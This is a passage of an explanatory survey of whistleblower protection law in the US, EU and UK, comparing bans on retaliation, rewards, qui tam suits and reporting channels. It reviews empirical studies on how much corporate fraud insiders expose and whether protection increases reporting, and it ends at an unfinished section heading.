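# Whistleblower protection as a governance tool: evidence from finance, tax and defence contracting, and what carries over to AI development

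## What does the law offer someone who reports an employer?

A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former employee or contractor, who reports an organisation's wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The recipient may be a manager, a regulator, a court, a legislator or, in some countries and under certain conditions, the public. Whistleblowers tend to know things that outsiders learn slowly or not at all, and they tend to suffer for reporting them. *Bounties for Bad Behavior* (Pacella, 2015), a law review article on informants who took part in the offence, lists exclusion from work activities, verbal abuse, missed promotions and reassignment among the common consequences. Legislators have responded with laws that make reporting less harmful to the whistleblower, and sometimes with laws that pay people to report.

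The law can offer payment as well as protection, and payment is the older idea. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019) traces reward schemes back at least to the Middle Ages, but finds that only the United States has used them extensively in recent decades. The United States began in 1863 with the False Claims Act, which targeted fraud on the Union army. It introduced its present form of rewards for tax informants in 2006 and added rewards for securities informants in 2010. Britain in 1998 and the European Union in 2019 chose protection without payment, and California has since extended protection to some employees of companies that develop the largest AI models. Legislators in all these places broadly hope that the laws will bring more wrongdoing to light and deter people from committing it.

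### Four instruments

People often use "whistleblower protection" for four different legal instruments: a ban on retaliation, a reward, a right to sue on the state's behalf, and a safe channel for reporting. These apply at different times, and a statute may contain one or several of them.

A ban on retaliation forbids the employer to punish the whistleblower and gives her a claim if it does. For example, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (in title 18 of the U.S. Code), an employee of a public company who loses her job for reporting fraud can claim reinstatement, back pay with interest, and special damages, including lawyers' fees. She has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and if the Secretary reaches no final decision within 180 days of the complaint, she may go to a federal court. These remedies come after the harm, and she still has to show that the punishment was connected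 to her report. Employers often answer that they dismissed her for poor performance, as Spagnolo and Nyreröd point out, and courts find causation hard to establish. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) shifts the burden of proof. Once a person shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds.

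A reward is a share of the money the state collects because of the report. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, sets the share at 10 to 30 per cent where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US financial markets, wins sanctions above $1 million. For tax, section 7623 of title 26 of the U.S. Code sets it at 15 to 30 per cent where more than $2 million is in dispute; in smaller cases the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has discretion. The percentages apply to money collected, so a whistleblower receives nothing if the company never pays the fine, or if the reported danger has not yet led to a penalty. Spagnolo and Nyreröd regard rewards as compensation for damage that courts cannot quantify, such as a career that stalls for undocumented reasons.

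Lawmakers must also decide whether to reward people who took part in the wrongdoing. Pacella discusses Bradley Birkenfeld, an employee of the bank UBS who went to prison for his part in an offshore tax fraud and in 2012 received $104 million from the IRS for exposing it. Tax law denies an award only to someone convicted for planning and initiating the scheme. Dodd-Frank denies one to anyone convicted of a related crime, so Birkenfeld would have received nothing from the SEC. Pacella prefers the SEC's rule, which still lets the agency pay unconvicted accomplices, because they often have the most important evidence.

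A whistleblower who can sue on the state's behalf doesn't depend on an official deciding to act. Among the American programmes that Spagnolo and Nyreröd compare, only the False Claims Act offers this right. Under title 31 of the U.S. Code, a private person, called the relator, can bring a lawsuit in the government's name, known as a qui tam suit, against whoever defrauded it. The relator gives the government the complaint and substantially all the material evidence. The court keeps the complaint secret, even from the defendant, for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the relator receives 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds. If it declines, the relator may continue alone and receive 25 to 30 per cent. The government can still settle or dismiss the suit over the relator's objection, after a court hearing.

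A safe channel lets someone report without the employer learning their name. It can be confidential, meaning the recipient knows the name and keeps it secret, or anonymous, meaning the whistleblower never gives it. Dodd-Frank offers both. The SEC may not reveal identifying information, with exceptions such as disclosure to a defendant in a public proceeding, and a whistleblower with a lawyer can stay anonymous even to the SEC until it pays an award. Tax informants who want an award cannot stay anonymous, because they must submit their information under penalty of perjury. The European Union directive requires firms with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. It lets each member state decide whether recipients must accept anonymous reports.

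No statute can guarantee that a whistleblower's identity stays secret. Spagnolo and Nyreröd note that a firm can typically work out who reported it, because few people had access to the facts and most whistleblowers raised the matter internally first.

Contracts can also block a reporting channel. Many employers ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements and, when they leave, a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the employer. Sarbanes-Oxley, the tax code and the statute for defence contractors each provide that no agreement can waive the rights they grant. The directive does the same, and it also protects people who report under its terms from liability for breach of secrecy. These provisions protect only reports that qualify, so a former employee who tells a newspaper something outside the statute may still be in breach of contract.

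### Seven statutes compared

A protected disclosure is a report that meets a statute's conditions on what is reported, to whom and how. These conditions vary widely among the seven laws below.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act, U.S. Code title 31 | Employees, contractors and agents; almost anyone may sue | Fraud on the federal government | A federal court and the government, under seal; the ban also covers other efforts to stop the fraud | Reinstatement, double back pay, special damages | 15–25% if the government takes the case, 25–30% if it does not |
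| Tax code section 7623, U.S. Code title 26 | Employees for the ban; any individual for the reward | Underpaid tax and tax fraud | The IRS; the ban also covers reports to the Treasury, Justice Department, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, double back pay, lost benefits, special damages | 15–30% above the $2 million threshold |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, U.S. Code title 18 | Employees of public companies, their subsidiaries and credit rating agencies | Mail, wire, bank and securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; fraud on shareholders | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages | None |
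| Dodd-Frank Act, U.S. Code title 15 | Individuals who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs | 10–30% where sanctions exceed $1 million |
| Defence contractor statute, U.S. Code title 10, section 4701 | Employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, subcontractors and grantees, outside intelligence work | Gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority, law-breaking on a contract; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, an inspector general, federal auditors, contract officials, law enforcement, a court, a responsible manager | Reinstatement, damages including back pay, legal costs | None |
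| European Union Whistleblower Directive, 2019 | Workers, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, suppliers' staff, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as procurement, finance, product safety and data protection | An internal channel or a public authority; the public under conditions | Full compensation and interim relief through national law | None |
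| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crime, breach of a legal duty, miscarriage of justice, danger to health or safety, environmental damage, concealment of any of these | The employer, a legal adviser or a designated regulator; others under stricter tests | Compensation from an employment tribunal, with no upper limit | None |

Most of these laws tie protection to a breach of law. The defence statute and the British Act also cover dangers to health or safety that break no rule. The directive goes less far, but it does cover acts that defeat the purpose of an EU rule without technically breaking it, and breaches that have not happened yet but very probably will.

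Legal protection depends on who receives a report as well as what it is about. Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank, the tax code and the defence statute all specify who may receive a report, and none of them includes journalists. The European Union directive does protect a public disclosure if the authorities took no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. It also protects one if the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little.

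### One employee, step by step

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, tests valves for a publicly traded American company that sells them to the Navy. In March she finds certificates for one batch that record pressure tests nobody ran.

When an employee is deciding whether to report, the reward and the lawsuit are remote. Her decision depends on whether she knows where to report and thinks it is safe to do so. In a modest provision for this stage, the defence statute requires the Defense Department to ensure that its contractors inform employees of their rights in writing, in the predominant native language of the workforce.

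Once Ruth tells the head of quality, section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code bans her employer from retaliating, because it covers reports to a manager responsible for addressing misconduct. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects her if she reasonably believes the false certificates amount to one of the frauds it lists. Dodd-Frank does not, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and Ruth has spoken only to her own company.

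In May the company dismisses her. She has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley and three years under the defence statute or the False Claims Act. She can also report to the Defense Department's Inspector General, with legal protection but no reward. If the company misled its investors about the tests, she can send the SEC an anonymous tip through a lawyer. Or she can file a qui tam suit, but she would need to act quickly, because once one is pending the U.S. Code bars any other private person from bringing a related suit on the same facts.

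Ruth files her suit, and the Justice Department begins investigating while the case is under seal. If the department declines the case because it doubts the claim or lacks staff, she still has the right to take it to trial herself. She then risks having to pay the company's legal fees if the court finds her claim clearly frivolous.

If Ruth won and the Navy's loss were $4 million, the company would owe at least $12 million, because the U.S. Code (2020) sets liability at three times the damages plus a civil penalty. Leaving the penalty aside, she would receive between $1.8 million and $3 million if the government ran the case, and between $3 million and $3.6 million if she ran it alone.

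If the certificates were honest and the Navy got exactly the valves it ordered, but Ruth found that their design made them likely to burst and kill someone, the defence statute would still protect her if she reported a substantial and specific danger to safety. She would get no reward, though, because nobody would have made a false claim and the government would have no money to recover.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

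The official statistics would include Ruth's suit, but not a rival firm that feared it also employed someone like Ruth and so dropped its own plan to skip the tests.

Two quantities are at stake. Detection is the share of wrongdoing committed that comes to light. Deterrence is wrongdoing that people do not commit because they fear a report. If *N* is the number of frauds committed in a year and *d* is the share detected, the number found is

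found = *N* × *d*

An agency knows the left-hand side. It knows neither *N* nor *d*, because nobody can count the frauds that nobody found.

Suppose firms in an imaginary industry commit 100 frauds a year and the regulator finds 20 of them. A whistleblower law then deters some firms, and the number of frauds falls to 80. Insiders also come forward more readily, and the regulator again finds 20. The detection rate has risen from 20 to 25 per cent, and undetected frauds have fallen from 80 to 60. Yet the regulator's annual report shows 20 cases both before and after the law, as it would if the law had done nothing, because the one-quarter rise in the detection rate exactly offsets the one-fifth fall in fraud.

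The case count can mislead in other ways. If frauds drop to 60 and the regulator finds 15, the law has deterred even more fraud, but the case count has fallen. If frauds rise to 125 for an unrelated reason and detection stays at 20 per cent, the count rises to 25, and the law's sponsors may well credit the law for the increase.

The statistics these laws require do not solve this problem, because they cover only what came to light. Under the European Union directive, member states submit annual figures on the number of reports that authorities received, the investigations that followed and their outcomes, and, where known, the damage and the sums recovered. Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to tell Congress how many awards it granted and in what types of cases. A rise in tips, meaning reports of suspected wrongdoing made to an agency, is even harder to interpret, because it can reflect more wrongdoing,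 more willing witnesses or more mistaken reports.

The authorities might have recovered some of the money linked to whistleblowers without their help. In a rough calculation for the American tax and securities programmes, Spagnolo and Nyreröd assume that 90 per cent of it would have come in anyway, and conclude that the programmes would still cover their administrative costs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 90 per cent is an assumption chosen to be harsh, and the costs include only the staff of the whistleblower offices. Investigators elsewhere in the agencies also spend time on every tip that looks promising.

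Researchers studying deterrence therefore look for a measure that changes with the amount of wrongdoing but does not depend on anyone reporting it, such as the tax an industry pays or irregularities in company accounts. They then often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If suspicious accounting falls by 9 per cent among firms under a new law and by 4 per cent among other firms, the law's estimated effect is a fall of 5 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and a federal law that covers every public company at once leaves few suitable firms for comparison. Accounts may also look cleaner because managers moved the cheating somewhere the measure does not cover, rather than because they stopped.

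## How much wrongdoing do insiders bring to light?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who exposed the frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about one in eight, more than any other single group except the companies' own management.

### Tracing each fraud to its source

Dyck and colleagues began with securities class actions, in which shareholders jointly claim that a company misled them. American law firms file these suits almost automatically when bad news knocks down a share price, so a list of them should miss few large frauds, but it includes many weak claims. Of 2,171 suits, 501 concerned American companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers dropped cases that judges dismissed, cases that settled for under $3 million, and cases where the wrongdoer was someone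 other than the company's management, such as a share underwriter. From the remaining 230, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong, leaving 216. They call these cases frauds, but the companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing, so some may have been negligence or mistakes.

For each case the researchers read about 800 news articles to find who first set the scandal in motion, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee famous for her warnings. A research assistant and at least one of the authors coded every case separately, and a year later the authors recoded them all without looking at the first answers. Share prices fell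 by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the dates they chose, which suggests the dates were right.

Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to spread bad news and to hide that they did. The researchers therefore reassigned a case to them if short selling in the three months before the exposure was unusually high compared with the previous year. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22.

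Management or the board disclosed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
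| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Press | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to look for misstatements, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to employees' easier access to information. An employee learns about a fraud in the course of ordinary work, while an outsider has to search for it. In the researchers' statistical model, having inside information raised the chance of being the one to expose a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave large cases more weight, perhaps because a big enough fraud makes the search worthwhile for a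 journalist or a short seller.

The figure for employees is probably too low. If an insider secretly tipped off a reporter and the article mentioned no source, the case counts as exposed by the press. The data also exclude frauds that an employee raised internally and the company stopped before they became public. The result also depends somewhat on judgement. For example, an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), put employees at 19 per cent and auditors at 14.

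In 37 per cent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. These employees chose to come forward, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse.

The same data offer an early, weak test of the ban on retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 frauds that ended before the Act and 5 of the 38 that ended after it, a fall from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues see no sign that protection encouraged anyone to come forward. But the later group is small, and the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after new rules made them more responsible for finding fraud. That rise reduced the combined share of everyone else, so the employees' share could fall even if they reported just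 as often as before.

### Health care and the pull of a reward

A qui tam suit under the False Claims Act is possible only when someone has defrauded the government. Health care companies get much of their revenue from public programmes such as Medicare, so their employees are more likely to be able to bring such a suit. In the sample, employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds that came out through someone other than management (41 per cent). In all other industries they exposed 19 of 135 (14 per cent), and chance would rarely produce so wide a gap.

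This is the pattern we would expect if rewards work, and the sums were large. The three awards that Dyck and colleagues could trace were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The two smaller ones are both listed for Donald McLendon, whose case involved two companies. The cases took five to ten years to pay out.

Health care may differ from other industries in other ways, and the researchers tested three of them. One is that rewards may attract baseless accusations. Of 30 suits against health care companies, 13 (43 per cent) failed the researchers' filters for weak cases, against 58 per cent elsewhere. (The paper prints 36.7 per cent for health care, which does not match its own counts, but both figures are below 58 per cent.) This is only partly reassuring, because these were shareholder suits filed by investors' lawyers, and a wave of baseless qui tam suits by employees might not show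 up among them.

Employees in regulated industries were no more likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud, so the health care gap does not seem to come from close regulation making people more sensitive to wrongdoing. The gap also remained after allowing for layers of management. Health care companies might have fewer layers, so that more staff can see what executives do, and companies with more layers did have fewer employee whistleblowers.

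Even so, the comparison rests on very few cases. If three of the seven health care employees had kept quiet and someone else had exposed those frauds, the employees' share would have been 24 per cent and the gap would have shrunk from 27 percentage points to about 9. Health care also differs from other industries in ways the researchers did not measure. Doctors and nurses have professional duties to patients, and many people may handle a false bill, which creates more witnesses. The False Claims Act applied throughout the period, so the researchers could not compare health care before and after rewards were introduced.

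The comparison could also understate the effect of rewards. The group of other industries includes defence contractors, whose employees can also sue for a share of the money, and rewards may have encouraged some of them to come forward. Overall, the contrast is good evidence that employees behave differently in health care, but weaker evidence that money is the reason.

### The frauds that nobody finds

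These percentages cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many did not, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies.

The idea is to compare companies under unusually close inspection with companies under ordinary inspection. Suppose two groups commit fraud equally often. Investigators examine one group so closely that they find every fraud, and they find 9 for every 100 companies. In the other group they find 3 for every 100. If the second group really contains 9 frauds per 100 companies as well, ordinary inspection must find only a third of them. In symbols, with *d* as the share of frauds that come to light in normal times,

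*d* = (rate of discovered fraud among other companies) ÷ (rate of discovered fraud among former Andersen clients)

Andersen's clients came under close scrutiny after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. They had to find new auditors, who did not want to inherit a hidden fraud, while journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for other scandals. The collapse was sudden, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in anticipation. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before December 2001 and came out by the end of 2003.

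They repeated the calculation for four kinds of misconduct. They estimated that the share found in normal times was 29 per cent for securities fraud that auditors detected, 34 per cent for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical error, 47 per cent for all securities fraud in class actions, and 52 per cent for cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action. They trust the two lowest figures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, a price-fixing agreement. Combining these two gives their best estimate, 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45).

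The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice may cast doubt on this, though judges unanimously overturned the conviction on appeal. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct in 1998–2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. A repeat of the comparison for 2004–2006, after the extra attention had presumably faded, found no statistically significant difference. However, former Andersen clients still had a higher rate of securities fraud, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

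The method also assumes that inspectors found every fraud among the former Andersen clients. If they found only 80 per cent, ordinary inspection would find about 26 per cent of all fraud, not 33. This is why Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum. The estimate could also be too high, because a new auditor has some incentive to blame a disgraced predecessor and might report borderline accounting choices as misstatements.

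In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, a detection rate estimated from accounting misconduct, suggests that about 10 per cent were committing one, detected or not, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. This assumes that the same rate applies to securities fraud of every kind. With the 47 per cent detection rate that the researchers estimated for securities fraud itself, the answer would be about 7 per cent. Both estimates describe companies around the turn of the century, and the researchers do not claim to know whether Sarbanes-Oxley has improved matters.

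The two studies can be combined to estimate roughly how much fraud insiders expose. Employees exposed 26 of 216 known frauds, or 12 per cent. If only a third of frauds become known, employees publicly exposed about 4 per cent of all frauds that large companies committed. The two studies define fraud slightly differently, and the figure leaves out secret tips to reporters and problems that companies fixed quietly after an internal complaint. Even if the true figure were three times as high, most frauds would still have gone unexposed by employees. Few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so a lot of knowledge about fraud never reaches anyone who could use it.

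### What a whistleblower adds to a case

Insiders can also help after a fraud has come to light, by showing investigators where to look and who knew what. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examines whether cases went differently when a whistleblower took part. A summary of an earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), describes 1,133 actions that the SEC and the Justice Department brought between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 145 (13 per cent) involved at least one whistleblower.

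The researchers adjusted for the length and severity of the violation, the fall in the share price when it became public, the number of senior executives involved, whether the company cooperated, and other factors that affect penalties. After these adjustments, when a whistleblower took part, penalties were on average $77 million higher for companies and $39 million higher for their employees, and prison sentences were nearly 22 months longer. Across the 145 cases with a whistleblower, the extra penalties total $16.9 billion, or 21 per cent of everything the agencies won in all 1,133 actions.

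Whistleblowers do not seem to have made cases shorter. In the draft, enforcement took about 10 months (11 per cent) longer in total with a whistleblower. In the published article, Call and colleagues report that regulators began proceedings sooner, which is compatible with a longer case overall because investigators then have more evidence to pursue. CFO, a publication for finance executives, reported that frauds tended to come to light faster when a whistleblower supplied the original tip, and that whistleblowers who joined after an investigation began were associated with heavier outcomes.

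Whistleblowers did not necessarily cause the larger penalties. Every case in the sample ended in enforcement, so the sample leaves out reports that led nowhere, whether because the SEC ignored them or because the accusation was wrong. The figures therefore cannot show what an average tip is worth.

Whistleblowers may also be more likely to appear in cases that would have brought heavy penalties anyway. A deliberate fraud involving many people has more potential witnesses, and courts punish deliberate fraud more severely. Part of the extra 10 months may also be due to how Call and colleagues counted complaints. They included any made between the start of the violation and the end of the proceedings, so longer cases gave people more time to come forward.

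To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated how likely each case was to attract a whistleblower, given its recorded features, and reweighted the cases to make the two groups more alike. The estimated effect grew slightly, with whistleblowers accounting for 27.5 per cent of all penalties and sentences more than 25 months longer. But reweighting corrects only for recorded features. If the agencies' files do not show how brazen a fraud was, or how many junior staff knew about it, the estimated effect can still include penalties that would have been imposed without a whistleblower.

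## Does protection from retaliation make people more willing to report?

Laws against retaliation assume that fear stops most employees who know about a fraud from reporting it. If that is right, people should report more when retaliation becomes less likely or less harmful. Experiments and field evidence broadly support this, but in the main experiment the extra reports did not expose more wrongdoing.

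### What an employee weighs

An employee who knows of wrongdoing can compare what a report might achieve with what it might cost her. In symbols, she reports if

*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*

Here *q* is how much her report raises the chance that someone stops the wrongdoing, and *V* is how much stopping it matters to her. *p* is how much the report raises the chance that her employer punishes her, and *L* is what the punishment would cost her. The formula leaves out people who would report from a sense of duty even if they expected nothing to change.

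Suppose Ruth, the engineer who found the false pressure-test certificates, thinks that reporting them carries a 30 per cent chance of losing her job, which would cost her $100,000. The expected cost is $30,000. If her report has a 50 per cent chance of getting the valves tested properly, she will report only if proper testing is worth at least $60,000 to her. Now suppose a ban on retaliation halves the chance of dismissal, and also halves the loss because she could claim back pay. The expected cost falls to $7,500 and the threshold for reporting to $15,000.

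The ban changes only *p* and *L*. If the authorities also became half as likely to act on a report, Ruth's threshold would rise again to $30,000. Employees do seem to consider whether the authorities will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that many employees are unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes, doubt that the regulator will investigate a tip, or fear retaliation. A ban on retaliation addresses only the fear of retaliation. Regulators increasingly issue press releases about cases in which a whistleblower helped, partly to address the other two problems.

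### Protection in the laboratory

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) used a game to observe wrongdoing that would normally stay hidden. About 650 students, almost all from the University of Hamburg, played in sessions of 30 rounds, and some could cheat while others could report them. In each round, the computer put the students into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions.

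The employer moved first and could gain 50 points by breaking a rule that protected the bystander. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a 60-point fine. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a 40-point wage. The instructions avoided words such as "misbehaviour" and "whistleblowing" so that students would not act out the role the words suggested.

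Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, and the rest were more productive. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all the less productive employees whether or not they reported. They dismissed 30 per cent of the more productive employees who reported and 1 per cent of those who did not. Replacing a more productive employee cost the employer 10 points, so some employers gave up money to punish employees for reporting.

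The clearest experimental evidence that protection makes people more willing to report comes from the first test, in which employers could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report. Productive employees reported 89 per cent of misconduct, up from 64 per cent, and less productive employees reported 97 per cent, up from 76 per cent.

However, employers cheated about as often with protection as without it, and the share of cheating that went undetected rose from 29 to 38 per cent. Prosecutors had become less responsive, investigating 65 per cent of reports when employees were protected, compared with 93 per cent when they were not.

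The prosecutors had reason to be wary, because false reports had also increased. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so investigating raised expected earnings only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71 per cent without protection and 58 per cent with it, so a prosecutor who cared only about money would have ignored every report from a protected employee.

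### Protecting sincere belief or protecting the truth

American and British law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that something is wrong, even if they are mistaken. Mechtenberg and colleagues represented this standard by protecting everyone who reported. They also tested a stricter rule that protected whistleblowers only if their reports proved true, and an intermediate rule that protected anyone whose report led to an investigation.

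The table shows the results. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for less productive employees and the second for productive ones. A false report is one made when the employer had done nothing wrong. The misconduct figures for the last two rules come from an earlier version of the study, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017).

| Who has protection | Misconduct reported | False reports when there was no misconduct | Share of reports that were true | Reports investigated | Employers who cheated |
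|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 71% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| Anyone who reports | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 58% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| Anyone whose report leads to an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 54% | 79% | 31% / 56% |
| Only those whose report proves true | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 76% | 79% | 20% / 46% |

Protecting only true reports removed most of the false ones, and employees still reported far more misconduct than they did without protection. Employers with less productive employees also cheated less, 20 per cent of the time compared with 38 per cent without protection. Under this rule, an employer who cheated could lose the right to dismiss a less productive employee, which made cheating less attractive. The fall in cheating is uncertain because it is statistically significant in the 2020 analysis but not in the 2017 analysis, which first averaged each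 student's decisions. Employers with productive employees cheated about as often as they did without protection.

False reports cannot fully explain why prosecutors became cautious. Under the strictest rule, 76 per cent of reports were true, more than without protection, yet prosecutors investigated a smaller share of them. They investigated the same share under the intermediate rule, where only 54 per cent were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports whenever whistleblowers have protection, even when few reports are false. In terms of the earlier formula, protection lowered both *p* and *q*.

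Real investigators may not react this way. In the game, a report was only a request to investigate, so prosecutors could not judge its content. An SEC investigator can read the documents that come with a tip and ask questions before opening a case.

A prosecutor who ignores some reports may even help whistleblowers. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Chassang and Padró i Miquel that if every report leads to an investigation and no investigation happens without a report, the employer can infer from an investigation that someone reported. A regulator can hide this by not acting on some reports. The experiment's main comparison could not test the idea because the employer saw every report.

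The 2017 version concluded that stricter requirements for protection led to better outcomes. The 2020 version cautions that the strictest rule is not a policy recommendation, partly because waiting for proof can leave a whistleblower without protection for years. It gives the example of Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Germany who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights affirmed that she deserved protection.

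The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for protecting sincere belief. Every employee in it knew whether the employer had cheated, so nobody could make an honest mistake. Ruth might have seen only two suspicious certificates and been unsure whether a colleague ran the tests elsewhere. A law that protected her only if she turned out to be right would give her a good reason to keep quiet.

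The 2017 version did test a related problem by making investigations miss 30 per cent of misconduct, so that a truthful whistleblower could end up without protection. Employees reported slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Employers cheated 32 per cent of the time with less productive employees and 65 per cent with productive ones, up from 20 and 46 per cent when investigations were always accurate. Real investigations can also miss misconduct, so the strict rule would probably deter less in practice than the table suggests.

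### Other ways to encourage a report

Rewards, legal duties to report and fines for staying silent can also change an employee's decision. A reward makes reporting more attractive, while a duty or a fine makes silence less attractive. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) compared these measures with protection in experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. In some cases, people offered a reward were less willing to report than people who were not. One explanation is that money can weaken a moral motive that was already strong enough to prompt a report.

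Later work is more favourable to rewards. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that payment made people significantly more likely to report and did little to weaken motives that depended on other people's approval. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the law and research in Europe and the United States, reports that economic theory also predicts that rewards give stronger incentives to expose misconduct, though with possible side effects. The experimental surveys measured what people expected to do in an imagined case, while the laboratory study measured what they did when small sums were at stake.

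How an employer describes protection can matter too. Many companies run hotlines for reporting misconduct, and their policies increasingly list the kinds of retaliation they forbid, such as dismissal or demotion. James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault tested such a list in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms* (2016), an experiment set in an imaginary audit firm. Accounting Today's *Anti-retaliation measures could backfire for whistleblowers* quotes their finding that the list can bring these threats to mind and significantly lower the chance that someone uses the hotline. A promise meant to reduce *p* can therefore raise an employee's estimate of *p*.

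In a release by the American Accounting Association, which published the study, Wainberg and Perreault say that a company's policy should still state that retaliation is forbidden, but should not describe retaliation vividly. They also suggest publicising cases in which an employee reported and suffered no retaliation. This advice is relevant to laws that require employers to tell staff about their rights, such as the American defence contractor statute. One experiment with an invented firm is weak evidence for rewriting such notices, but a regulator could cheaply test different wordings on real employees.

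### When losing a job costs less

A national law usually covers everyone at once, so Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) instead studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce what an employee expects to lose if she is dismissed. In the formula, *L* falls while the law on retaliation stays the same.

They counted complaints that workers at individual workplaces filed with the safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). When benefits rose, so did complaints, violations and penalties at those workplaces. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor relations with employees, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This supports the idea that fear of retaliation was holding workers back. There would be less reason to expect this concentration if benefits had increased complaints for some unrelated reason,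 such as a general change in how readily people contacted the government.

The study is the best evidence here that the cost of retaliation affects real reports about employers. But it measures the effect of unemployment benefits, which are more dependable than a legal ban on retaliation. A worker can receive benefits without proving that her employer dismissed her for complaining, whereas under a ban she often has to fight over that point. A ban might therefore have a smaller effect than an increase in benefits, even if it entitles workers to more.

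Reporting can also fall when it suddenly seems more dangerous, as happened in North Carolina. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials told a group of largely Hispanic construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro to attend a safety meeting, then arrested the undocumented workers who came. Grittner and Johnson (2020) found that the raid discouraged complaints to OSHA. No law on retaliation had changed, but workers now had reason to fear the agency that took their complaints. An agency that shared information with immigration officers could discourage complaints in the same way without a raid.

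### Does protection invite self-serving reports?

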